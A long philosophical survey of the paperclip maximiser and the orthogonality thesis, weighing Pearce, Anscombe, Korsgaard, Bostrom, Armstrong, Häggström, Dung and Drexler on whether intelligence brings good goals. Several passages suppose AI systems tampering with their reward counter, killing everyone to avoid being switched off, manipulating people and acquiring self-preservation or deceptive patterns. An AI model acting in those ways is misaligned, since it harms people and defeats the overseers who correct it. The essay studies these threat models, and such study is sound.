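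Pearce has the stronger argument on this last point. People have actually been in agony, whereas his critics made up the feeling that makes paperclips compelling for the sake of argument, so the two cases are not quite symmetrical. He is also right that a complete description of a burn does not seem to tell someone who has never felt pain what a burn feels like. Yudkowsky's account of knowledge as the ability to narrow down the possible states of the world may leave that out.

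But suppose Yudkowsky conceded this and gave the machine the experience. Kawoomba, another commenter, pointed out that a machine that modelled a suffering person in enough detail might have a part that suffered. Somebody replied that this would make a difference only if that part had some control over what the machine did. Painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock does not make it swerve to avoid a person's head. CCC, who had asked why a paperclip maximiser would care about pain at all, thought it might avoid damage so it could keep making paperclips, but would let itself be destroyed if that led to more of them.

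Pearce insisted that "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself". That may be true of the part of the machine that suffers, but it doesn't follow that the part that makes plans would be disturbed too. A general can read an accurate report of his soldiers' wounds without feeling pain. Pearce would say that the general has not fully understood the report. But if the only evidence of full understanding is that a person changes his behaviour, Pearce has made it true by definition that nobody fully understands agony and ignores it.

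The disagreement is therefore mainly about premise 2. Pearce's critics did not need to deny that agony is bad, and Yudkowsky said that happiness was objectively important, in the sense he gave those words. They denied that the importance of agony or happiness must move every agent that knows about it. The design Yudkowsky described is good evidence for that claim about what an agent would do, but premise 2 is about what an agent has reason to do. A machine could know all about agony and keep making paperclips even though it had an excellent reason to stop.

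Pearce tended to treat these two claims as one, which made his position easier to attack. He could have accepted that the machine would carry on and still called it irrational, as we might call a smoker who fully understands the risks. He would then have had to show that another creature's agony is a reason for a machine that wants only paperclips, and the machine's indifference would not be evidence for or against that.

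## Whether merely wanting something gives a reason to pursue it

A defender of the paperclip maximiser could accept that agony is bad and still think that the machine has a reason to make paperclips, just because it wants them. She might add that a hungry person's reason to eat is no better than the machine's. Some philosophers who reject this view follow Elizabeth Anscombe in thinking that people can't intelligibly want a thing, or at least have no reason to pursue it, unless they see something good in it. Others follow Immanuel Kant in thinking that anyone who takes the means to her ends already accepts a requirement that could not have come from her desires.

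### Mud, radios and grass

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud (quoted in Tenenbaum 2013, *Guise of the Good*). When we ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought we would then try to find out what seemed desirable about it. If he replied that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that he happens to want this, she thought he would be talking "fair nonsense". He could easily have made sense, for instance by saying that he likes the cool feel of mud on his hands.

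Anscombe's questions resemble Hume's about exercise, but she thought they stop for a different reason. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, illustrates her view with a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow, because any farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with. The questions stop because the farmer has said what is good about the cow, not because he has run out of answers, as Hume's man does when he reaches a sentiment. "It hurts" might end the questions about the dentist in the same way as the farmer's answer, if the feel of pain shows that it is bad.

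The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. As Smithies and Weiss develop the case in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, the radio man acts intentionally, because what he does depends on his beliefs and his other desires. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired up with explosives. Quinn concluded that the man has no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside. His state may explain why he reaches for the switch, but it doesn't make doing so sensible.

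Rawls (1999) was more generous in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about the consequences. If this man by nature enjoys only counting grass, and has no feasible way to change, then his plan will centre on counting grass, and doing so is good for him.

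Rawls thought such a man would be surprising, because people usually enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. He called this the Aristotelian Principle. But he regarded it as a fact about human psychology, and his definition of a person's good doesn't depend on it.

Rawls and Quinn may not disagree, because Rawls's grass-counter enjoys counting, while Quinn's radio man gets nothing from turning on radios. A paperclip maximiser without feelings is more like the radio man. Even if making paperclips were good for the machine, Rawls would not allow it to do whatever its plan requires. He held that people may pursue their good only within the limits of justice, so the grass-counter may not evict a family to count the grass on their lawn.

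### Why the radio man has no reason

Quinn gave no argument for his verdict, but Smithies and Weiss offer one. They think a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection alone, that she has one. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios and that it benefits nobody. He can discover his disposition to turn them on only by watching what he does. Even after he discovers it, they argue, being disposed to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it.

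The point about self-knowledge wouldn't apply to a machine that could read its own design. The argument against the machine therefore rests on the claim that being disposed to do something gives no reason to do it. Many people will find this plausible, but a subjectivist who thinks that any motive gives its owner a reason will reject it.

Smithies and Weiss think that feelings supply what the radio man lacks. When we are hungry, we feel drawn to eating, and this gives us some reason to eat, though other reasons may outweigh it. They use David Lewis's madman to show that a feeling can occur without the usual motivation. He sometimes feels pain as we do, but has no inclination to prevent or stop it. Conversely, a creature with no feelings could behave just as we do, and Smithies and Weiss would say that its motives gave it no reason to act.

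On this account, an unfeeling paperclip maximiser has no reason to make even one paperclip. But the account doesn't support the view that paperclips are the wrong thing to want, because a machine built to feel drawn to paperclips as we feel drawn to food would have some reason to make them.

### Whether people can want just anything

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud is puzzling partly because of its grammar. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant means that he wants to eat one, while someone who says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand means that he wants to catch one. We can tell because we know what people usually want, but we have no such knowledge about a saucer of mud. If someone says that he wants a saucer of mud brought to him and placed in his hands, however, we understand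 him perfectly, which is why we think he is weird.

The paperclip maximiser's goal is clear in the sense that we know what it would be for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Anscombe could reply that we still don't see why anyone would want that. Lenman agrees, but thinks a want can be baffling without being nonsense. In his view, we call things desirable because people steadily want and like them, so if we find nothing desirable in a heap of paperclips, that may just show that we don't want one.

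Ordinary life also provides counterexamples. Gosling describes a man on holiday who looks for a restaurant because he wants breakfast, and who is surprised when someone asks him what is good about breakfast. He may say that he enjoys it, or that it keeps him going through the morning, but he hadn't thought of either before, so neither can have been his reason for setting out. If Anscombe added breakfast to her list of things that need no further explanation, she would find it hard to keep out lunch and tea, and eventually paperclips. If she didn't, she would have to say that the man's reasoning is defective. Gosling finds this somewhat plausible, because the man has never considered whether breakfast matters. But other people have considered it and would be scandalised by the question, and a paperclip maximiser might react the same way if asked about paperclips.

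People also seem to want things they think are bad. Tenenbaum mentions a losing squash player who feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, and St Augustine, who said he stole a pear because stealing it was forbidden. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman complains that the agent who acts only for what he regards as desirable "is, let's face it, a square".

Defenders of Anscombe's view can answer that the squash player's desire is like a visual illusion. Hitting the opponent may look good to a player who knows it isn't, just as two lines may look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. This seems a reasonable account of that case. But if wanting something is enough to make it look good in the relevant sense, then paperclips look good to the machine, and the machine passes the test.

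Anscombe had a stricter requirement that would avoid this result. As E. J. Bond notes in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she thought that what a person sees in the thing he wants must really be one of the many forms of good, even if he is wrong to think the thing has it. A man who drinks a useless tonic for his health meets this requirement, because health is a form of good. The machine meets it only if being a paperclip is also a form of good. Most of us would say it isn't, but someone who accepts the argument about paperclips will ask how we know. We can't use Anscombe's test to answer this, because we need to know which things are good before we can apply it.

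### Working out what a stranger wants

Some philosophers have thought that we can't attribute just any desire to an agent, because we attribute desires to make sense of what it does. Donald Davidson held that we can interpret other people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and that they mostly want things we can see the point of wanting. Lewis noticed that any behaviour fits countless combinations of belief and desire. A woman who fills a kettle may want tea, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that filling it will bring her one. He thought we should choose the more reasonable combination when several fit. On his view, we should say that people want a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

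These principles make it hard to attribute a strange final end to a human being. Rawls accepted that, if we met the grass-counter, we would first try other explanations. Perhaps he acquired an aversion to people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. We would look for such explanations because we know a great deal about human beings.

We would have far less reason to expect a familiar motive in the machine. Suppose it fills warehouses with paperclips, never sells any, and turns down every offer of music, company or rest. A desire for paperclips would explain this better than any human motive. Engineers might also find the goal in its design. Lewis's principle wouldn't rule this out, because it only helps us choose between interpretations that fit the evidence.

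Davidson's view is harder to apply, because he thought we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. But the machine would agree with us about a great deal. It would believe that steel is heavy and fire is hot, and it would want electricity and spare parts for reasons we could easily follow. That seems enough to make sense of one strange final end. If Davidson still thought the machine had no desires, it would behave the same way, and we would need another word for what drives it.

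### What Humeans can say about the radio man

Humeans can deny that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios. Street ties a creature's reasons to its values, and she thinks that valuing something includes taking some considerations to count in favour of doing things. The radio man takes nothing to count in favour of turning on radios, so Street can agree with Quinn that he has no reason to do it. But unlike Quinn, she would say that a creature that coherently valued turning on radios had a reason to do so, however pointless that seems to us.

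Lenman answers that reasons come from stable patterns of desire, and that we shouldn't expect to find them in a single desire. If the radio man wanted to hear music because he expected it to give him pleasure, and also wanted to avoid a joyless life that he would later regret, nobody would think he lacked reasons.

Lenman's account more clearly supports the view that ordinary people have reasons to pursue what they want than the view that the paperclip maximiser does. Lenman doubts that a creature whose only desire was to keep eating plankton would ever form the concept of a reason. The paperclip maximiser is much cleverer and has many instrumental desires, but they all serve a single final end. If having reasons depends on having many wants that support and check one another, the machine may have a goal without having reasons. If a large enough set of instrumental desires is sufficient,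 it has reasons to make paperclips. Lenman's account doesn't settle which is right, but the machine isn't making a mistake about what is good on either reading.

### What desire cannot supply

Most people who think that reason cannot assess final ends still believe that people ought to take the means to the ends they have. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) asks what this "ought" could mean. A friend who tells me that I ought to see a dentist about my tooth might only be predicting that I would want to go if I understood that going would make me happier, but then she hasn't advised me to do anything.

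Korsgaard thinks that a requirement of reason must be something a person can fail to meet. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a factual mistake but isn't irrational. If everyone who failed to take the means to an end had either made a similar mistake or didn't really want the end, nobody would ever break the rule that people should take the means to their ends, and the rule would just describe how people behave.

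She also thinks that people who recommend satisfying as many of our desires as possible are relying on more than this rule. Someone may have to give up something she badly wants to satisfy more of her other desires, and the rule about means doesn't require her to prefer the larger total. If we say that an addict doesn't "really" want heroin, we may be presenting a view about what is worth wanting as a fact about his psychology. This is a good objection to people who think prudence consists only in taking effective means, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which has no competing final ends to sacrifice.

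In the abstract of her paper on instrumental reason, Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, draws a bolder conclusion: we are not required to take the means to our ends unless reason also requires us to have some ends. Together with what she argued in her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who has an end ought to take the means to it.
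2. It must be possible for her to fail to do what she ought to do.
3. If her end were just whatever moved her most at the time, she couldn't fail. A woman too frightened to ring the dentist would simply have stopped having the end of saving her tooth.
4. So having an end involves committing oneself to it, and treating it as worth pursuing even when one is frightened or tempted.
5. Her desire alone does not make the end worth pursuing. She treats it as worth pursuing because she has chosen it on reflection.
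6. So she treats her capacity to choose ends, which is her rational agency, as a source of value, and must value it.
7. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too.

If this argument works and applies to the paperclip maximiser, the machine has to stop turning people into paperclips, because people are rational agents whose choices matter. It could probably still make paperclips from steel that nobody else needed. The argument would limit what the machine may do to others to get paperclips, but it would not show that wanting them is wrong.

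### Kant on inclination

Kant would have accepted much of the argument about paperclips. He thought we can learn only from experience which things will please us, so principles based on our inclinations can't be laws for every rational being. He thought this applied to the desire for happiness too. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, he defined happiness as "the sum of satisfaction of all inclinations", and inclinations depend on how a creature happens to be made. He could therefore agree that human appetites, like a desire for paperclips, can't be derived from logic or known a priori.

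But Kant held that we can know the moral law a priori, and that respect for it can move us to act. He would therefore reject premise 1, that all of a person's motives rest on basic drives. He would also deny that reason permits every final end, since the moral law forbids any end we can pursue only by treating people merely as means.

Kant distinguished the moral law, which he called a categorical imperative, from hypothetical imperatives, which tell us what to do if we have a certain end. In a 2024 essay on Kant's arguments, Korsgaard asks why someone who accepts hypothetical imperatives would doubt the categorical one. A Humean can answer that hypothetical imperatives require much less of us, since someone can believe that bakers ought to use ovens if they want bread without believing that anyone ought to want bread.

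### Where Korsgaard's steps are open to doubt

Some philosophers reject step 1. In *Against All Reason*, Stephen Finlay finds no version of the rule about means that people could both break and reasonably be expected to follow, and he suggests that no such rule of reason exists. On his account, the demand to take the means comes from each particular desire for an end. A Humean who agrees with Finlay can't criticise people for breaking a general rule of instrumental rationality, but she can still say that a woman who avoids the dentist is frustrating her own desire for healthy teeth.

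Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than being moved by a desire. But he doubts that a person who chooses an end has to endorse it, as step 4 requires. A man may think that he shouldn't have an affair, choose to have one anyway, and arrange it skilfully. If he booked a hotel room and then forgot to tell his lover where it was, he would fail to take the means to his end, even though he thinks the end is bad.

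Street thinks instead that the rule about means holds because it is part of what valuing an end involves. If a woman says that she values saving her tooth, and knows that only a dentist can save it, but sees no reason to ring one, we should doubt that she values saving it. Some critics say that Street has accepted a rule that holds whatever anyone wants, and might as well become a Kantian. But her rule only describes what valuing an end involves, without specifying which ends to value.

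Step 6 seems the weakest. A gardener may think her roses are worth tending because they are beautiful, without thinking that her choice makes them worth tending. She may value her capacity to choose only because it helps her look after them. The paperclip maximiser could likewise value its own agency only as a means to paperclips, and human agency only while people were useful. Korsgaard could reply that the beauty of the roses gives the gardener a reason only if she endorses it as one. But it doesn't follow that her endorsement makes the roses worth tending.

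A machine that never failed to take the best means, like the one Yudkowsky described, would also raise a problem for Korsgaard at step 2. If a requirement must be something an agent can fail to meet, the rule about means is not a requirement for this machine, so Korsgaard can't say that the machine has accepted one requirement of reason and must accept others. She could say instead that it isn't a full agent, but that leaves open whether it has any reason to become one.

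### Shmagents

The philosopher David Enoch raised a similar question in 2006 about constitutivism, which tries to derive requirements from what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard takes this approach. She holds that agents aim to constitute themselves, which roughly means making themselves into unified beings who can act. Enoch imagined someone who replies that he doesn't care whether we call him an agent and is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aims that all agents must have.

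*Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) compares the shmagent to someone who doesn't care about chess. The rules of chess determine how a player may move her knight, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the rules can't supply that reason.

Ferrero answers that we can't step outside agency to ask whether to take part in it, as we can with chess. A woman can get up from the chessboard and ask whether chess is worth her time, but she is still an agent while she asks. Even if she decides to stop being an agent for the night by taking a sleeping pill, she has to act as an agent in weighing the reasons for taking it and in swallowing it. Velleman has likewise argued that a shmagent who debates whether to be an agent is giving and asking for reasons, so he is already doing what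 he says he doesn't care about.

This is a good reply to a philosopher who pretends to be a shmagent. But Olof Leffler points out in *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) that it overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency when they consider whether to be agents. The paperclip maximiser may not even consider the question. It might argue with us, but only as a way to get our steel. Ferrero accepts that some things can be wholly indifferent to agency, and he doesn't think they threaten his view. That seems right if he only wants to explain why agents have reasons. But it means he can't use the inescapability of agency to show that an indifferent machine has a reason to change.

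Other defenders of constitutivism don't rely on agency being inescapable. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that both sides misunderstand where agency's norm gets its authority. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man may have reasons to look after his daughter even if he had no reason to become a father. If Paakkunainen is right, Enoch's objection doesn't refute Korsgaard, but we would still need to know whether the paperclip maximiser is an agent of the relevant kind.

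We could ensure that a paperclip maximiser counts as an agent by choosing a less demanding aim for agency. Velleman suggests that the aim of action is conscious control of one's own behaviour. He contrasts someone who catches a falling cup by reflex with someone who catches it because he has decided to. A sophisticated paperclip maximiser could easily know what it was about to do and do it for that reason, so it would be an agent on Velleman's account. But it could meet his standard while making paperclips, just as we can while eating lunch. If we instead require agents to value rational agency wherever they find it, the machine falls short, but it can reply that it was never trying to be an agent in that sense. Constitutivists would need an aim that the machine must already have and that making paperclips at our expense would frustrate. None of these accounts supplies one.

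### Wanting pleasure for no reason

If one of these arguments succeeds, though, people who pursue pleasure merely because they want it have no more reason to do so than the machine has to make paperclips. Anscombe accepted "it is pleasant" as a good answer to "what do you want that for?", but only because being pleasant is a way of being good. Someone who just wants pleasure, and sees nothing good in it, is like the man with the saucer of mud. An addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys is close to a real-life radio man, although Smithies and Weiss could say he has some reason to take it if he still feels drawn to it.

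Kant's argument has the same consequence, because a craving for pleasure comes from inclination, just as a drive to make paperclips would. A man who ignores his neighbour's calls for help because he doesn't want to leave his warm bath is acting on an inclination that nobody could know a priori. If the moral law requires him to help her, his desire for pleasure doesn't excuse him any more than a desire to make paperclips would.

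## What the paperclip maximiser shows about intelligence and goals

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used paperclips as an example, mainly to argue that a machine much cleverer than any human need not be wiser or kinder than we are, or even pursue anything more worthwhile than making paperclips. Many people had assumed that it would. People who discuss the example often confuse the question of what such a machine would want with the question of whether it would have any reason to want it.

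### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom began his 2012 paper by warning against projecting human motives onto other minds. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem not to have considered why a giant bug would be attracted to a woman. An alien would have evolved, so we might expect it to care about food, injury or its young, but a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a particular island than one with human values.

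Bostrom called his general claim the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so we can move along one without moving along the other. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, and claimed that an agent could exist at more or less any point on it. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning.

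The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Having any goal may also take some intelligence, if a goal has to connect properly with the way an agent makes decisions. The thesis only concerns which agents are possible, so engineers might still find it very hard to give a superintelligent machine the goal they intended.

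Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone would support the thesis, because the machine could then learn any number of truths without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong:

1. The machine might want paperclips so strongly that this desire outweighed any motive its beliefs gave it.
2. However intelligent it became, it might never acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
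3. Its design might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire, although it still steered the world towards paperclips.

The first possibility is ordinary. A man may believe he should visit his mother, feel some inclination to go, and stay at home because he would much rather watch the football. Hume's opponents can accept that such people exist.

Bostrom wrote about intelligence rather than rationality to leave open whether the machine's goal is rational. He even allowed that there might be objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But a machine could lack the faculty needed to fully understand them and still plan extremely well.

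The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This doesn't entail that wanting paperclips is as rational as wanting pleasure. Parfit could have accepted the thesis and still thought that the machine was wasting the universe's resources by turning them into paperclips.

An objectivist might nonetheless hope that the thesis is false. If all highly intelligent agents ended up with the same final goals, whatever goals they started with, that would be some evidence that those goals are worth having, just as we trust a measurement more when independent laboratories agree on it. But she doesn't need this evidence, since a question can have a right answer even if intelligent people keep disagreeing about it.

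### Armstrong's arguments

Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because a machine whose goal is to be much less efficient won't stay highly intelligent, and a machine that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

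One of Armstrong's arguments uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever we choose to reward. AIXI can't be built, because no computer could carry out its calculations, but Armstrong asks us to imagine asking a similar agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would share its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that even this agent would fail.

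Armstrong posted an early draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, and a commenter objected that AIXI maximises a signal it receives, not anything in the world. Such an agent might do better by tampering with its paperclip counter than by making paperclips. In the published version, Armstrong limits the argument to goals we can measure and sets aside the difficulty of measuring them. The argument therefore doesn't fully show that a true paperclip maximiser is possible. But a machine that maximises only the reading on a counter is no closer to human values, so this gap gives little support to the view that intelligence brings wisdom.

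Armstrong's argument about oracles is better. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connected one to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips. The second machine could ask what would happen if it bought a steelworks, bribed a minister or did nothing, and then choose whatever led to the most paperclips. Together, they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Someone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop giving accurate answers when someone used them for a bad purpose.

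Armstrong also notes that human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that people can pursue someone else's goal well at gunpoint. He suggests building a similar threat into a machine. One part would want above all to survive, and a second part would destroy the first unless the number of paperclips went up. The first part would still want only to survive, so the example is weaker evidence about final goals than about behaviour, but the machine as a whole would act much like one that wanted paperclips.

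The thesis could fail in two ways. There may be some kinds of goal that no superintelligence built by us could have, which Armstrong calls incompleteness. Or all such machines may end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence. He finds convergence harder to believe, and quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Convergence would have to happen even if the designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. And if machines tend to end up with goals that nobody gave them, it isn't clear why they should all end up with the same few.

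That question is a little unfair to believers in convergence, who can say that a chess computer never thinks about anything except chess. More interestingly, a commenter on the draft suggested that a machine may be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it is good at philosophy, and that anyone good enough at philosophy may arrive at the same goal. Philosophers dislike arbitrary distinctions, and the ultimate philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. The reply in the discussion was that getting rid of arbitrary beliefs helps an agent reach its goal, whatever it is, but getting rid of arbitrary goals doesn't. A machine that knows it wants paperclips won't get more of them by worrying that they are arbitrary. This seems right for a machine with a definite goal, but it doesn't settle what would happen to a machine that began,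 as people do, without knowing quite what it wanted and had to work that out by reflection.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is worth wanting

Some objectivists expect convergence because they think a good enough reasoner would discover truths about value. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. Observation doesn't establish these truths, so perhaps the machine could also work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and change its behaviour accordingly. We can imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, but that doesn't make one likely. We can also imagine one that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it takes to be a myth, and nobody expects such a machine to exist. Someone impressed by this comparison might give the orthogonality thesis even odds rather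 than reject it.

Chappell thinks the Tuesday man is irrational, but he doesn't expect intelligence to correct this. He thinks intelligence is close to structural rationality, which he calls procedural, while substantive rationality is closer to wisdom. He compares the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many clusters, each coherent and defensible. Reasoning usually takes a thinker towards greater coherence, and so towards some cluster. If nothing marks out the true beliefs, a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach them, however well she reasons.

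An objector can answer that reasoning sometimes gives people new insights, as well as making their existing beliefs more consistent. That is plausible, but she then has to explain why intelligence should bring insight into value, when brilliant philosophers still disagree about so much of ethics. Calculus is also a poor comparison. A machine would have to correct its mistakes in calculus because they would make its factories worse, but it could build excellent factories while being wrong about what is worth wanting.

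*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, describes how superintelligences' goals might converge without starting from ethics. A machine can pursue any goal better if it understands the world, so superintelligences might investigate the universe far more deeply than we have. They might discover a God, or some purpose behind the universe, that changed their goals. But this purpose might have nothing to do with us, and machines that started out friendly might conclude that people don't matter. If so, convergence would not justify either human appetites or the goal of making paperclips.

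### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the way people use the orthogonality thesis in arguments about the danger of AI. They think those arguments have roughly this form:

1. People may well build a superintelligent machine, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. A machine of any level of intelligence could have any goal.
3. So a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity.

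Müller and Cannon say that premise 1 is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, while premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching goals. A machine that surpassed us at everything would also surpass us at ethics and at judging which goals are worth having. Their example is a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would realise it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it might improve its chances by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

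Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could certainly consider this thought, but its conclusion would depend on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", then killing everyone isn't bad if it doesn't change the number of wins, and a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to see this. If it means something like "breaking more of the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and not care.

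He also thinks the machine could reconsider its goal but would normally keep it, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. One exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the paperclip maximiser took up nature conservation, and promised to look after 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

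Häggström concludes that both premises of the argument about danger need only instrumental intelligence. This seems right, since a machine that was better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering could get out of control even if it was hopeless at ethics. But he goes too far when he suggests that we may as well count all intelligence as instrumental. Any mental skill can serve a goal, but it doesn't follow that this is all it can do. Müller and Cannon could also object that he leaves out the most natural meaning of "bad", in which killing everyone is just bad, regardless of the machine's goals or the Ten Commandments.

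Häggström takes this possibility seriously. He says it would save us only if three controversial claims were all true:

- Moral realism: there are objective truths about morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what they are.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knew them would act on them.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 41% favoured internalism, so no more than 41% can have favoured all three. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

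Häggström admits that some of his arguments would fail if the Tall Order were true. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't abandon its goal of making paperclips. Häggström had answered that a machine that did this had never been a paperclip maximiser, since its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now concedes that this was slightly circular, because it assumed that a machine could have making paperclips as a fixed final goal. But he doubts that the Tall Order is true, and points out that even if it were, we might not survive. If only pleasure mattered morally, a superintelligent machine might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

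### Knowing what is right and not caring

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) makes a point about morality like the one Yudkowsky made to Pearce about misery. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have no motive to do what they recommended. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, so it allows for a superintelligence that reasons well about morality. This at least partly answers the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to the ethical features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If he is right, a superintelligence would probably be good at moral thinking, but it might use that skill only to predict and manipulate people.

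On a strong version of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Dung accepts this for the sake of argument but thinks that people misunderstand what it implies. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could speak expertly about right and wrong and be entirely unmoved. They say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgments, perhaps because she uses "wrong" to mean only "what other people call wrong". They can say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong but still turns everyone into paperclips, so internalism gives us no reason to expect such a machine to stop.

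An internalist might add, as Pearce did about agony, that the machine doesn't fully understand, but that wouldn't make it any worse at making paperclips.

### Goals that evolved and goals that did not

The maximiser's goal has no history, because we can stipulate any goal we like in a thought experiment. Human drives evolved. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes them as "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. They act in place of natural selection, as when an animal that finds poisonous berries bitter spits them out before they can kill it. Evolution added many more selectors, including pain, thirst, fear and curiosity. Later ones often work further ahead, as when someone avoids a thorn bush because she can imagine stepping into it. Heylighen stresses that nothing in an organism combines the selectors' outputs into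 a single score. A hungry man, for example, may eat whatever he likes, then remember after a few mouthfuls that he wanted to lose weight.

People's final ends also change. Someone may come to care about animals for their own sake and give up meat, or lose her faith and no longer want to serve God. Dung suggests comparing the machine's goal with our drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. That comparison is fairer, since reasoning has rarely stopped anyone from being hungry. But a hunger striker can refuse to eat for the sake of another final end, whereas the machine has no other final end.

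The AI systems of 2026 are unlike both people and the maximiser. Developers build large language models, the kind of system behind most chatbots, without writing a final goal into them. They first train the model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to earn a high score from people or an automatic test.

Dung thinks that when a system learns by reinforcement, the scoring rule seems to determine its final goal, at least in the thin sense in which such a system has goals. Developers can train systems to do well by almost any scoring rule, and he regards this as some evidence for orthogonality. He mentions systems that learned to score highly in video games by exploiting a flaw, such as by circling endlessly. He leaves open whether every scoring rule could produce a system that can handle the full variety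 of the real world.

Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, objects to equating rewards with wants. Training a system to win a game doesn't in itself make it want to play. Developers use rewards to adjust the system, which need not seek them. This seems right, since someone who trains a dog with biscuits may end up with a dog that wants biscuits, one that wants to please her, or one that just sits when told. We therefore can't infer a system's goal from its scoring rule. But the objection suggests that the same training could lead to several different goals, so it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

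Drexler's main point is that AI development, unlike natural selection, doesn't directly favour systems that try to keep themselves going. Natural selection worked on whole organisms, and those that failed to look after themselves left no descendants. Developers select settings and designs that do useful tasks well, which Drexler compares to breeding cattle and dogs for traits that people like. He expects AI systems to show what he calls "responsive agency", applying their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. He doesn't rule out AI systems pursuing goals of their own. They can pick up patterns of ambition and self-preservation from human writing, and some kinds of training might make such patterns persist. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues that the spread of a deceptive model, unlike that of a gene, doesn't depend on whether it succeeds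 in what it does, which in the model's case is deceiving.

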